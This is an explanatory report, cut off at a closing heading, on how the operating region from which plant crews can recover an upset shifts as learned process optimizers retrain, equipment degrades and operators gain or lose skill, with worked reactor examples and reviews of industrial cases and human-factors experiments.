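# How the range of plant states that operators can recover drifts over time

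## The operating region from which a crew can recover a plant

The recoverable region of an industrial plant is the set of operating points from which the crew on duty can return the plant to a safe, stable state after a specified upset. An operating point is the combination of temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at which the plant is running. An upset is a disturbance that pushes the plant away from its operating point, such as a failed pump or a sudden change in the feed. The recoverable region matters most where software chooses the operating point. The crew then has less to do from hour to hour, but must still be able to recover the plant when the software fails, is switched off, or can't handle an upset. The takeover is the moment when the crew resumes control.

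Any calculation of this region eventually goes out of date because equipment wears, crews change, and software that learns from data alters where the plant runs.

### What an optimizer does

Process plants have layers of control. At the bottom, simple controllers each hold one variable at a target value, called the setpoint. For example, a controller might open a cooling valve slightly whenever a reactor runs too hot. Above these controllers, an optimizer chooses the setpoints to cut cost or raise output. Many plants already have a forerunner of this, advanced process control (APC), which is established model-based software that adjusts many setpoints together. A learned optimizer goes further by deriving its model, or its whole method of choosing setpoints, from data. Some of the data may come from a simulator, and much of the rest comes from the historian, the database that stores a plant's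 past measurements and control moves.

The most profitable operating point is often near a limit. A hotter reactor may make more product per hour, and unused cooling capacity brings in no revenue. An effective optimizer will therefore tend to use up slack that a cautious operator would have left.

Software of this kind was running in live plants before 2026. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI agents directly control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, checked their reliability, and then brought them into the plant in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 percent less power, and operators intervened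 manually far less.

The Borouge project in Abu Dhabi is more ambitious because it covers a whole control room. Borouge makes plastics at a very large complex in Ruwais. In August 2025 it announced a trial of AI-powered control-room operations there with Yokogawa (Borouge, 2025), and it tested a system from the American company Honeywell the same year. In January 2026 Borouge declared the Honeywell proof of concept complete after running it in live production. It saw potential for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs. These are Borouge's own projections from the trial, and it had yet to assess how far to extend the system across the site.

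Honeywell introduced the product in June as Experion Cognition, with commercial release planned for the third quarter (Honeywell, 2026). It makes recommendations and takes some decisions on the operator's behalf. By November the parent group, Borouge International, was speeding up its use of AI worldwide, aiming to generate $100 million in value from it by 2027, according to TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026). A Honeywell assistant on trial at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery has less authority. It helps operators decide faster but leaves the decision to them.

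### Why people remain the fallback

A learned model is most reliable near its training data, and a serious upset tends to push a plant outside the conditions those data cover. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", so someone else must handle the rest. Instruments also fail, and an optimizer that receives a false temperature will act on it. Suppliers are cautious even where the hazards are milder than in a chemical plant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reported that the company's technology chief expects humans to run the new building-management platform for now.

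Automatic protection covers part of the remainder. When a variable reaches a preset limit, a trip shuts equipment down without operator action. But a trip responds only to conditions that its designers foresaw, it can halt production for days, and a sudden shutdown brings hazards of its own. When the plant is outside the range the optimizer can handle but has not tripped, people who can work out what has happened may be able to do something less drastic.

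The nuclear industry has formal rules, based on time, for how much a plant owner should leave to operators. The standard listed in GlobalSpec's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets requirements for deciding whether operators may take a safety action by hand or an automatic system must take it. If operators take the action, the design must give them an amount of time that matches empirically supported response times.

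### Time available and time needed

The same comparison of times defines the recoverable region. Time available is how long the plant takes, after the upset, to reach a limit beyond which recovery fails. Time needed is how long the crew takes to notice the upset, diagnose it and act effectively. At a date t, the region R(t) contains every operating point x for which the first is at least as long as the second:

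R(t) = { x : time available (x, equipment at t, upset) ≥ time needed (x, crew at t) }

The operating point affects both the time available and the time needed. A hotter reactor is closer to its temperature limit, which shortens the time available. If the crew has seldom run the plant at that temperature, the readings will also be less familiar, which lengthens the time needed. The upset must be specified because a crew that can recover the plant after a pump failure may be unable to do so after a power cut. An owner concerned about several upsets needs the operating points from which the crew can recover the plant after any one of them.

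Nuclear regulators work with nearly the same pair of quantities. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to judging what operators do by hand during a fire, divides the crew's time into diagnosis time and implementation time. Implementation time includes fetching tools, walking to the equipment, operating it, and checking that the action worked. The Commission starts timing at the cue, the first sign that operators need to act. The definition used here starts at the upset, so the crew's time also includes any minutes before anyone notices the problem.

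In the 2005 Texas City refinery accident, the control board did not show clearly that more liquid was entering a tower than leaving it, and so did not alert operators to the dangerous level. *Pushing Process Limits Without Compromising Safety* (Coward, 2016) cites this finding from the official investigation as an example of a common cause of accidents.

Engineers can use simulations to calculate the time available to operators. In a separate report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts used a computer model of a nuclear plant to estimate how much time operators would have to prevent core damage. In one case, the plant loses its normal water supply and operators must start the backup supply by hand.

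The time needed is harder to estimate, since crews differ and the same crew does better on some days than on others. The Commission's 2007 guide distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. One success in three attempts within the time available shows that an action is feasible. Calling it reliable requires evidence that different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. Drills also tend to give times that are too short, because the door is unlocked, the handwheel turns freely, and on a running plant the operator may only mime closing the valve. The guide's remedy is to add extra time to the drill time.

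The time needed used to define the recoverable region must be one that even the slowest crew can dependably meet, because an upset at a plant that runs around the clock may fall to any crew. If three crews need 12 minutes and a fourth needs 15, the time needed is 15 minutes. Using the average, 12.75 minutes, would include states from which the fourth crew could not dependably recover the plant. An owner could tighten the optimizer's limits only when the slower crew is on duty, but would first have to know each crew's time.

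### A reactor in numbers

A hypothetical reactor, also used in later sections, illustrates the inequality with numbers. Its reaction gives off heat, which a cooling system removes. An automatic trip shuts the reactor down at 300 °C, so the crew must recover it before it reaches that temperature.

In the upset, the reaction releases 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, while the cooling system, even when clean, removes at most 9.4 MW. The surplus of 0.6 MW, or 0.6 megajoules (MJ) every second, stays in the reactor. The reactor and its contents have a heat capacity of 60 MJ/K, meaning that 60 MJ warms them by one degree. The temperature therefore rises by 0.01 °C a second, or 0.6 °C a minute, and for a starting temperature T

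time available = (300 − T) / 0.6 minutes.

The weakest shift needs 15 minutes from the start of the upset until its action stops the rise. The temperature climbs 9 °C in that time, which gives

highest recoverable temperature = 300 − 15 × 0.6 = 291 °C.

The crew needs 15 minutes to deal with the problem. It would have 25 minutes starting from 285 °C but only 10 from 294 °C, so the reactor would trip before the crew finished.

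Honeywell reports that its control-room software predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in several pilots. If such a warning let this crew stop the rise 5 minutes sooner, the time needed would drop to 10 minutes and the limit would go up to 294 °C. But where the same platform runs the plant and predicts the alarms, the crew may have to take over because the platform has failed. They then face the upset without the prediction, and the limit is still 291 °C.

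The result is sensitive to its inputs because the rate of rise is a small difference between two large numbers. If the heat release were one percent higher, at 10.1 MW, the temperature would rise 0.7 °C a minute and the limit would fall to 289.5 °C. A small loss of cooling would have a similar effect.

The example also holds heat release and heat removal constant during the upset. A real reaction speeds up as it heats, so the true limit is lower than 291 °C, and the error can be large. Suppose the reaction's activation energy, which governs how strongly its rate depends on temperature, is 100 kilojoules per mole. Near 291 °C, its heat release then grows by almost 4 percent per degree. If the upset began at 291 °C with a release of 10 MW and cooling stayed at 9.4 MW, the reactor would reach 300 °C in about 5 minutes instead of 15. The constant-heat version is useful for following the arithmetic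 and comparing one change with another, but nobody should use it to set a real limit.

A margin of minutes needs more evidence than a margin of hours, even when the arithmetic is done properly. According to the Commission's guide, a short justification should be enough when operators have several hours for a simple action. When they have tens of minutes at most and the action is complex, the analysis must be much more rigorous, and a plain pass-or-fail calculation may not be possible.

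### Three boundaries that are easy to confuse with it

A plant can be outside the region from which its crew can recover it while still within all its other boundaries.

| Boundary | What sets it | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment limits | Design, materials and trip settings | Damage, a leak or an automatic shutdown |
| Data support | The recorded data that the optimizer's model rests on | The model's predictions are no longer trustworthy |
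| Permitted range | The owner's decision | The optimizer may not choose the point |
| Recoverable region | Time available against time needed | The crew runs out of time |

Equipment limits are based on what the hardware can withstand. *Writing in the Margins* (2021), a conference paper on safe operating limits, distinguishes the normal limits, within which a process runs best, from a margin beyond them where a plant can tolerate temporary operation. Neither the normal limits nor the margin measures how fast people can respond. At 299 °C, the example reactor has not reached its trip limit, but its crew would have less than two minutes to respond.

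The data support consists of the operating points close enough to recorded data for the optimizer's model to be trustworthy there. Suppose the historian holds data from six calm months at 294 °C. A model could learn from these data to predict yield and energy use at that temperature very well. But the cooling kept up throughout, so the records contain no evidence on whether a crew with 10 minutes to act could have recovered the plant if the cooling had fallen behind.

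The permitted range is the set of operating points that the owner allows the optimizer to choose. It is the only one of these boundaries that someone can change simply by deciding to, and it should lie inside the other three. Keeping it there takes work because, as Coward points out, modern control systems track no boundaries other than alarms. The documented limits are spread across several databases or kept in paper files, while small capacity improvements push the process toward or past its original design limits. The recoverable region is even harder to track because it depends partly on people and no instrument measures it.

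### What moves

The condition of the equipment affects how much time a crew has to recover the plant. Fouling, the build-up of deposits on equipment surfaces, reduces heat transfer or flow. Catalysts lose activity as they age, which means that they give a slower reaction than they did when fresh under the same conditions. A plant that makes up for this loss by running hotter moves closer to its temperature limit.

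The time needed to recover a plant depends on the crew. Practice shortens it, while staff turnover and skill fade, the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice, can lengthen it. Honeywell presents its system as a way for less experienced operators to run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That may well be true while the system works, but after a takeover, the relevant time is how long those operators need without it.

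The optimizer changes both the plant's operating point when an upset begins and the state it hands over to the crew. If two reactors are at 288 °C, one with its cooling valve half open and the other with it fully open, the crew can open the valve further only on the first. An optimizer that learns can also widen the range in which it operates. When it runs the plant near the edge of its data support, the range of states its data covers, it adds records there and the support grows. The owner may then widen the permitted range too. This report calls this process self-expanding support.

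These changes can happen at different times and in different directions. An owner who sets the limit of the permitted range at 290 °C and never changes it can find a year later that the weakest shift can no longer recover the reactor from that temperature. To find this out in time, the owner has to revalidate the limit, which means checking with new evidence that it still guarantees what the owner intended.

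## What new data and retraining do to the optimizer's operating range

A learned optimizer can start running a plant at new operating points even if the equipment and permitted range stay the same. It chooses among permitted points where its model can predict the plant's behavior well enough, and retraining on new data changes where the model can do that. New data usually add points to choose from, but fewer than the volume of data suggests. The optimizer can also shift the plant's operating point without being retrained.

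### The retraining cycle

In each cycle, the optimizer runs the plant while the historian records the results, and engineers or an automatic job then retrain the model with the new records included. Retraining lowers the model's uncertainty at operating points near those records. Many optimizers reject actions with uncertain outcomes, so they accept more actions after retraining. If the cheapest of the newly allowed operating points is at the edge of the range, the optimizer moves the plant there, and the historian starts recording data there.

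*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a live system that went through this cycle every day. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane used it to run the chillers that make cold water for air conditioning on a university campus and in a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, the software picked a combination of temperatures, flows and running equipment. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 measurements that had to stay within limits. The networks shared one design but started from different random values, so they tended to agree where data were plentiful and disagree where data were scarce. The system used the standard deviation of their ten predictions to measure uncertainty.

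The software added one standard deviation to each prediction before comparing it with the limit. In the example reactor from the previous section, suppose the owner's limit is 290 °C and the model predicts a peak of 288.5 °C at some setpoint. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, the sum is 291.5 °C and the software rejects the setpoint. If new data reduce the standard deviation to 0.95 °C while the limit and the prediction stay the same, the sum is 289.45 °C and the software accepts the setpoint.

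Among the remaining actions, the software usually picked one with low predicted energy use and low uncertainty. In 5 percent of its decisions, it instead favored promising actions whose outcomes it could not predict well. This exploration gave the next day's training more varied records.

### An uncertainty rule in numbers

A simpler rule shows how far the range can spread. Suppose the model predicts the peak temperature of the example reactor at each setpoint, and the owner admits only setpoints where the standard deviation of the prediction is at most 1 °C. Before any data arrive, it is 3 °C everywhere. Each observation carries measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C. After n independent observations at one setpoint,

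standard deviation = 1 / √(1/3² + n/2²).

This gives 1.66 °C after one observation, 1.28 °C after two, 1.08 °C after three and 0.95 °C after four. The setpoint enters the optimizer's operating range with the fourth observation.

Observations at one setpoint also reduce the uncertainty at its neighbors. How much depends on the correlation ρ, which expresses how closely the model expects its errors at two setpoints to match. With unlimited data at the visited setpoint, the neighbor's uncertainty falls to

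standard deviation = 3 × √(1 − ρ²).

A neighbor correlated at 0.95 ends up at 0.94 °C, and the rule admits it. One correlated at 0.8 stays at 1.8 °C however long the optimizer runs at the visited setpoint. The cutoff is a correlation of about 0.943. Even the neighbor correlated at 0.95 is still at 1.3 °C after four observations, and the rule admits it only after 30.

To convert correlations into temperature differences, suppose setpoints 2 °C apart have a correlation of 0.95, and setpoints d degrees apart have a correlation of 0.95 raised to the power (d/2)², a common assumption for smooth responses. The 0.8 neighbor is then a little over 4 °C away. An optimizer with ample data at 285 °C may then go to 287 °C but not to 289 °C. Once it has run at 287 °C for long enough, it may go to 289 °C as well. Four such steps of 2 °C extend its range from 285 °C to 293 °C.

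Later steps can be longer, because a model with data at two setpoints can extrapolate the trend between them. Under the same assumptions, unlimited data at both 285 °C and 287 °C would admit setpoints almost 4 °C above the hotter one. The creep stops where going further would bring no financial gain, or at the edge of the permitted range unless the owner moves that edge. The rule doesn't take the crew into account, so it treats 291 °C, the highest temperature from which the weakest shift could recover the reactor, like any other setpoint. A later section discusses whether that makes the cycle dangerous.

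### What the cooling systems achieved

The best-known system of this kind cooled Google's data centers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that it had moved from advising operators to controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and predicted the effect of possible actions. It estimated its confidence in each action and eliminated those with low confidence. It then checked its choice against safety constraints the operators had written, and the local control system checked the instructions again when they arrived. Operators could take back control at any time.

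Energy savings, measured against the period before AI control, rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. Over about the same time, the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Google had at first confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao wrote that the boundaries would expand as the technology matured.

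Savings rose as the amount of data grew, but that is weak evidence that the data caused the savings. Savings also grew during the chiller tests that Luo and colleagues ran in 2021 with a similar core algorithm. They suggested that the growth could have come from a better model trained on more data, software fixes made during the tests, or autumn weather that left more room to optimize, but they could not separate these effects. Their system alternated days with a well-tuned conventional controller for three months and saved 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

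In the chiller tests, people also widened the permitted range. Engineers and building managers first wrote down every limit they could think of, which had never been necessary. Some of these limits conflicted, which left the software with no allowed action. Others barred the software from actions that it would otherwise have taken and that the conventional controller was already taking. The engineers worked with Trane to relax those limits, basing their decisions on a comparison with the conventional controller and not on the uncertainty rule.

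Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a more gradual extension at a commercial data center in China. Their software learned from historical records alone. The center's operator first let it control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a server room, then 6 once it had proved effective, and finally all of them. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21 percent and broke no temperature limit. The operator's evidence for extending the software's control was its performance under normal operation.

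Savings from different sites are hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the reported figures may be of little use to operators for predicting savings at their own facilities. The published accounts are more useful as descriptions of the mechanism. None of those discussed here reports how far Google later expanded the optimizer's boundaries.

### Why more data may add little

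The worked example assumed independent observations, but readings taken a minute apart on a steady plant are far from independent. If 90 percent of each reading's error carries over to the next, about 76 readings contain as much information as four independent ones. Process plants produce enormous numbers of such readings because they are built to run steadily. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) repeats an old description of the resulting datasets as "data-rich but information-poor".

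Automatic control causes a deeper problem, which Siang and colleagues illustrate with a distillation column. Operators return some of the condensed product to the top of the column, a flow called reflux, and more reflux makes the product purer. But the plant's records show high reflux together with low purity, because the controller raises the reflux whenever purity drops. A model trained on these records without accounting for the controller would predict that more reflux makes the product less pure.

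A little algebra shows why more records don't help. Let r be the reflux and y the purity, both as deviations from normal. The column follows

y = b·r + d,

where b is positive and d stands for disturbances, such as a change in the feed. The controller sets

r = −k·y.

A plot of purity against reflux is then a straight line with slope −1/k. This slope depends only on the controller, so it can't be used to estimate b, the effect of reflux on purity. More records would fall on the same line. Real controllers are less exact, but the tighter the control, the closer the data come to this line.

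Engineers can break the pattern by deliberately making small changes to the reflux that do not respond to purity. The changes in purity that follow reveal b. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that a sufficiently varied probing signal makes data from a controlled process informative enough to identify a standard class of models, even if the setpoint never changes. However, *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) points out that the plant is less well controlled during such an experiment.

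Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, measured how much the source of the data matters. On a large server floor at Google, they trained the same kind of model on three sets of records and let each version control the cooling for about a day:

| Training data | Average cost of fan power and water (relative units) |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of deliberate, random exploration within a safe range | 110 |
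| A week of records from the existing controllers | 118 |
| 3 hours of the optimizer's own choices, without exploration | 140 |

The week of ordinary records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration but produced a worse model. Data from the optimizer's own choices produced the worst model, although it covered a wider range of control settings than the ordinary records did. Conditions differed somewhat between the test days, but the ranking was the same in all four combinations of warmer or cooler supply water and higher or lower server load.

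Luo and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from training only on their optimizer's own records, even though they had about ten times as many from the conventional controller. The conventional controller followed fixed rules and repeated many of the same actions, and models trained on its records often ignored the actions altogether. The results probably differ because Luo and colleagues' optimizer explored by trying uncertain actions on purpose, while the one that Lazic and colleagues tested always took the action that looked best. An optimizer that never explores can therefore produce months of records from the edge of its range and learn little about what its own actions do there.

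Large volumes of steady data can even do harm. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) warns that in a single very large record, the rest of the data swamps the informative parts. Lazic and colleagues guarded against this by updating their model only with examples it had predicted badly.

Records also cluster at constraints. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006), APC's model-based controllers make money by holding a process at the limits where it is most profitable. If the example reactor runs for six months with its cooling valve fully open, the recorded valve position never changes, so the model cannot learn from those months what moving the valve does. The plant may also respond differently once it leaves that limit and reaches another.

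Finally, old records become outdated. Luo and colleagues observed that chillers lose capacity over months or years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up. Chillers regain efficiency at once when cleaned, so records from before the cleaning describe a machine that behaved differently. A new controller can also make old records outdated. In a sugar mill discussed in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, changing the controller altered the data so much that earlier experiments no longer helped with modeling.

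The uncertainty rule can account for staleness only if the model's predictions become less certain as its records age. Suppose aging adds 0.05 °C² a month to the variance of each prediction in the reactor example. A setpoint just admitted after four observations has a variance of 0.90 °C², and it drops out of the range after two months without new records. The data support then shrinks wherever the optimizer no longer operates. A model that gives old and new records equal weight would still produce a standard deviation of 0.95 °C years later, and the setpoint would stay in the range.

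### Support from simulated data

A plant owner can also simulate training data instead of waiting for operating records to accumulate. In November 2026 the German chemical group Evonik described COMPAS, a system in use at its Evonik Oxeno business in Marl and Antwerp. Historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, so the team built a conventional simulation from physical laws and measured material properties, and checked it against real operating data. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models on the results. The models reproduce the simulation's results in a fraction of a second, far faster than the simulation can calculate them.

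Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 percent in the first applications to the production of 1-butene, a raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules. Plants of this kind often run with a safety margin on product quality, and the models help operators find operating points where keeping that margin takes less energy. COMPAS shows its recommendations on a dashboard, and a human operator makes the decision.

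The data support can therefore widen without any operating experience, provided the owner accepts simulated records in place of real ones. The whole simulated region can become available at once, rather than in small steps as in the reactor example. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a similar approach of supplementing historical sensor data with simulated conditions that have not yet occurred in the data centers. Yokogawa's agents at Fadhili also trained on a simulator before they ran the plant.

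For simulated data, disagreement between neural networks is a poor measure of uncertainty. Networks trained on the same million scenarios will agree closely, even where the simulation is wrong. If they agree to within 0.1 °C but the simulation has an error with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the true uncertainty is still 2 °C. The 1 °C rule should reject the setpoint, but it will admit it if disagreement is the only measure of uncertainty. Checking the simulation against operating data helps most where such data exist. Elsewhere, the owner relies on the physics being right and on the equipment still matching its description.

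### Retrained and neglected models

Retraining changes both the set of available points and which of them looks best, and the plant may move as soon as the new model takes over. Suppose the optimizer of the example reactor picks the hottest setpoint at which the predicted peak, plus a margin of 1 °C, stays within 290 °C. When the model was new, the peak was 1 °C above the setpoint, so the optimizer chose 288 °C. A year later, the peak is 3 °C above the setpoint. With the old model, the optimizer still chooses 288 °C, and the true peak is 291 °C. With a retrained model, it immediately switches to 286 °C. If maintenance then restores the original behavior, the optimizer returns to 288 °C after the next retraining.

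Engineers commonly correct a steady offset like this one by comparing predictions with measurements. Siang and colleagues describe this practice for models that estimate product quality between laboratory tests. Measurement errors carry over into the correction, and the correction helps less when the model is wrong about the effect of an action.

Maintenance can make an accurate model wrong, as a case from the chiller tests shows. One chiller's temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply-pipe sensor, which was used to check compliance with a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). The software learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have produced water at 47 °F, over the limit, until the software learned to adjust or something overruled it.

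APC has a longer record of such trouble. *Oil & Gas Journal* reported in 2006 that APC controllers and related optimizers commonly lost half their original value within three years. It estimated that 25 percent of controllers failed within months of startup, and that another 40 percent, which had inadequate support and no monitoring, failed within about three years. Only 10 percent, which had adequate support and online monitoring, delivered growing benefits. These figures are rough and twenty years old, and they come from a trade article that argues for monitoring tools. The article lists fouled heat exchangers, faulty instruments, changed production rates, and departing engineers who leave inadequate documentation as causes, and these still apply to software that learns from data.

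When a controller deteriorates, operators switch it off or narrow the limits within which it may move. Either response changes where the plant runs, and narrower limits also make the next round of training data less varied. A neglected optimizer can therefore end up with a smaller operating range than it started with.

Government guidance now treats this deterioration as a distinct risk. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with other US agencies and counterparts in six other countries, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It defines model drift as a loss of accuracy over time when a model receives data that its initial training data did not represent, and adds that changes to the production process can also affect performance. It advises owners to update and validate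 their models regularly, test refined models in simulation before deploying them, and set safe operating bounds that reveal both drift and model changes that affect safety. The guidance is voluntary and does not specify how often owners should take these steps or how much drift is acceptable.

CISA also advises owners to set thresholds at which control returns to systems without AI. The chiller software, for example, handed control back to the conventional controller if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no allowed action. When the model has drifted, the conventional controllers and the crew take over from wherever the optimizer has moved the process, which may be a point where they have rarely run it themselves.

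## What crews learn from watching an optimizer run the plant

When an optimizer moves a plant to a new operating point, operators see the readings there every day and may work out why the software moved the plant there. If this experience helps them recover faster from an upset, the recoverable region widens without anyone having planned it. Experiments support the idea that people can learn how a process behaves by watching it, especially if they try to predict what it will do next. There is much less evidence that watching teaches them to control it under time pressure.

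### The parts of a recovery

After an upset, the crew must recognize what state the plant is in, predict how it will respond to possible moves, and carry out the chosen moves before time runs out. *Is Something Wrong?*, Gawron's 2019 review of research on how people detect failures, cites a similar division from 1976 into detection, identification and corrective action. Skill at one part does not guarantee skill at another. *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* cites Landeweerd's argument that controlling a process directs attention forward to what happens next, while diagnosing a fault means reasoning backward.

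Suppose the weakest shift at the example reactor spends 5 of its 15 minutes noticing and recognizing the upset, 4 predicting the plant's response and choosing moves, and 6 carrying them out. If watching the optimizer cut the first step to 4 minutes and the second to 2, the shift would need 12 minutes in total. With the temperature rising 0.6 °C a minute, the highest recoverable temperature would rise from 291 °C to 292.8 °C. Even a shift that recognized and predicted everything instantly would need 6 minutes to act, so its limit would be 296.4 °C. But if operators who no longer handle the controls noticed the upset 2 minutes later, the limit would drop from 291 °C to 289.8 °C.

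It is hard for operators to learn how a plant responds to changes by watching it under automatic control. An operator who only watched the distillation column described earlier could conclude, as a badly trained model would, that reflux makes the product less pure. Someone at the controls could test that conclusion by changing the reflux slightly.

### Failure detection by watchers and controllers

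Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether watching a system made people better at controlling it later, and whether controlling it made them better at watching it. Some of the eighteen students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, while others watched an autopilot do it. At random moments the cursor began to respond differently, so keeping it on target took more anticipation. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change.

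According to *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens's conference paper on the experiment, one group of students controlled for three days and then monitored for three, another did the reverse, and a comparison group monitored for all six. The first day of each three-day period was for training and the other two were for testing.

Controllers detected changes faster and more accurately than monitors. Students who had controlled first also became better monitors than students who had never controlled. Extra practice does not explain this, because the comparison group did not improve in its second three days. Students who had monitored first had an advantage as controllers on the first test day, but it disappeared by the second, and the overall difference was not statistically reliable. With so few students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest lasting benefit from monitoring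 first.

Kessel and Wickens expected controllers to do better partly because they can test a guess by making a move, and also because they can feel the system's response through the joystick. But Gawron reports that in their comparison, detection was no worse with a joystick that didn't resist the hand than with one that did. That makes the results somewhat more relevant to control rooms, where operators get little physical feedback from a screen and keyboard.

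A plant optimizer may be harder to monitor than this autopilot, which followed fixed rules. Kessel and Wickens pointed out that a monitor sees a weaker signal of a failure if the autopilot adapts to it. Similarly, if an optimizer opened the cooling valve further as cooling weakened, the temperature would stay level, and a crew watching only the temperature would see nothing wrong until the valve was fully open.

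Research on pilots is mixed on whether people detect failures better when they control a system by hand or when they monitor its automation. Gawron describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside view. They took longer to notice a failure when they were steering the affected axis than when the autopilot was, and they missed failures only on axes they were steering. In a later experiment by other researchers, people detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they ran the engine task by hand and less than 40 percent when they monitored its automation.

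Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect a failure if it gives them direct clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues. Landing an aircraft blind takes a great deal of attention, more than following a target on a screen. By this reasoning, a crew relieved of demanding manual control might notice some failures sooner, if nobody fills the free time with other work. In another of Wickens and Kessel's experiments, mental arithmetic made people monitoring a system worse at detecting failures. Handling reports and permits could have a similar effect in a control room.

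### Learning to control a simulated process

Detecting a failure is only the first step in recovering from it. Wallach (1996), in *Learning by Observation in Complex Task Environments*, tested how well people could control a simulated plant, modeled on a real coal-fired power station, after watching someone else use it. In both of his experiments, 40 engineering students were split into two groups. One group explored the station freely, changing settings and testing ideas, while each student in the other group watched one of the explorers. Then all the students had to control the station.

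The watchers knew more about the station than the explorers did and controlled it better. When students thought aloud, the watchers more often explained to themselves why the station behaved as it did, while the explorers mostly described its behavior. Wallach's one-page summary does not give the size of the advantage. His watchers also saw more informative behavior than steady automatic operation, because the explorers were changing settings to learn. Crews watching an optimizer hold a plant at its most profitable point see far fewer such experiments.

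What people do while they watch also matters. Osman (2007), in *Factors Mediating the Success of Observation-based Problem Solving*, had 64 students observe a simulated water tank before controlling it themselves. They saw how changes in salt, carbon and lime affected oxygen, chlorine and temperature. The relationships were simple: adding 100 units of carbon raised the temperature by 104. The groups differed only in their instructions:

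| Instruction while watching | Later knowledge and control |
|---|---|
| Pay close attention to the changes | Better |
| Pay attention, but avoid making predictions | Worse |
| Judge whether the worker at the controls reaches set targets | Worse |
| Judge the worker, but also make predictions and check them | Better |

In *Seeing is as Good as Doing*, Osman (2008) found that both watchers and people at the controls performed better, and could become highly skilled, when they had to work out rules for how the system behaved. Osman believes this explains why watchers did worse than people with practice in two experiments from the 1990s. In one, the experimenter discouraged watchers from testing hypotheses, and in the other, watchers had to learn a rule passively.

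A crew that only checks whether the optimizer keeps the plant within its limits has much the same task as the students who judged whether the worker reached the targets, and this is a poor way to learn. The crew may watch the optimizer meet every target for months and still not know which move would bring the temperature down fastest.

The water-tank results suggest that watching helps people learn to predict, but they are little evidence that it helps people learn to act in time. The tank changed only when someone changed an input, and students could study the values for as long as they liked. *The Role of Observational Learning in Automated Instruction of Complex Tasks* describes a closer test of handling skill, a computer flight task that required little thought. People who had watched did no better than people who had not, and those who had practiced did better than both groups. On a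 second flight task that required more strategy, watching helped only the women. This is weak support for the idea that watching teaches strategy better than it teaches handling, but it fits the other results.

### Taking advice and handing over control

Before Google's software controlled data-center cooling directly, operators checked and carried out each of its recommendations themselves. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators said the software had taught them some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. They also said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Google then built the system that controls cooling directly.

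The operators kept noticing new strategies after they no longer had to do the manual work. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed to see the software use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. So operators can discover a strategy by watching the software control the plant directly. But this account comes from the developers, and it includes no test of whether operators could use the new strategies without the software or recover the cooling from the new operating points.

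When an optimizer only gives advice, operators move the equipment themselves and repeatedly see how it responds at the new operating point. They lose this practice when the optimizer controls the plant directly. Operators at plants that use Evonik's dashboard also get this practice, because a person makes the decision there. At Fadhili, operators rarely have to intervene, so they get less of it.

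Following advice is still different from working out what to do. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in *Fault management in supervisory control*, had 30 maritime students diagnose faults with one of two support tools. One tool required students to enter the symptoms before it gave advice, while the other gave the correct action immediately. Both tools gave the same advice, but students with the immediate tool took more wrong actions. When they later worked without the tools, both groups performed equally well, although the students who had entered symptoms solved problems in a more structured way.

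Even a good advisory system gives operators little practice in recovery if the plant stays stable. They may become skilled at moving the reactor from 286 °C to 288 °C and still have no experience handling a loss of cooling at 288 °C.

### What Go and chess players learned from machines

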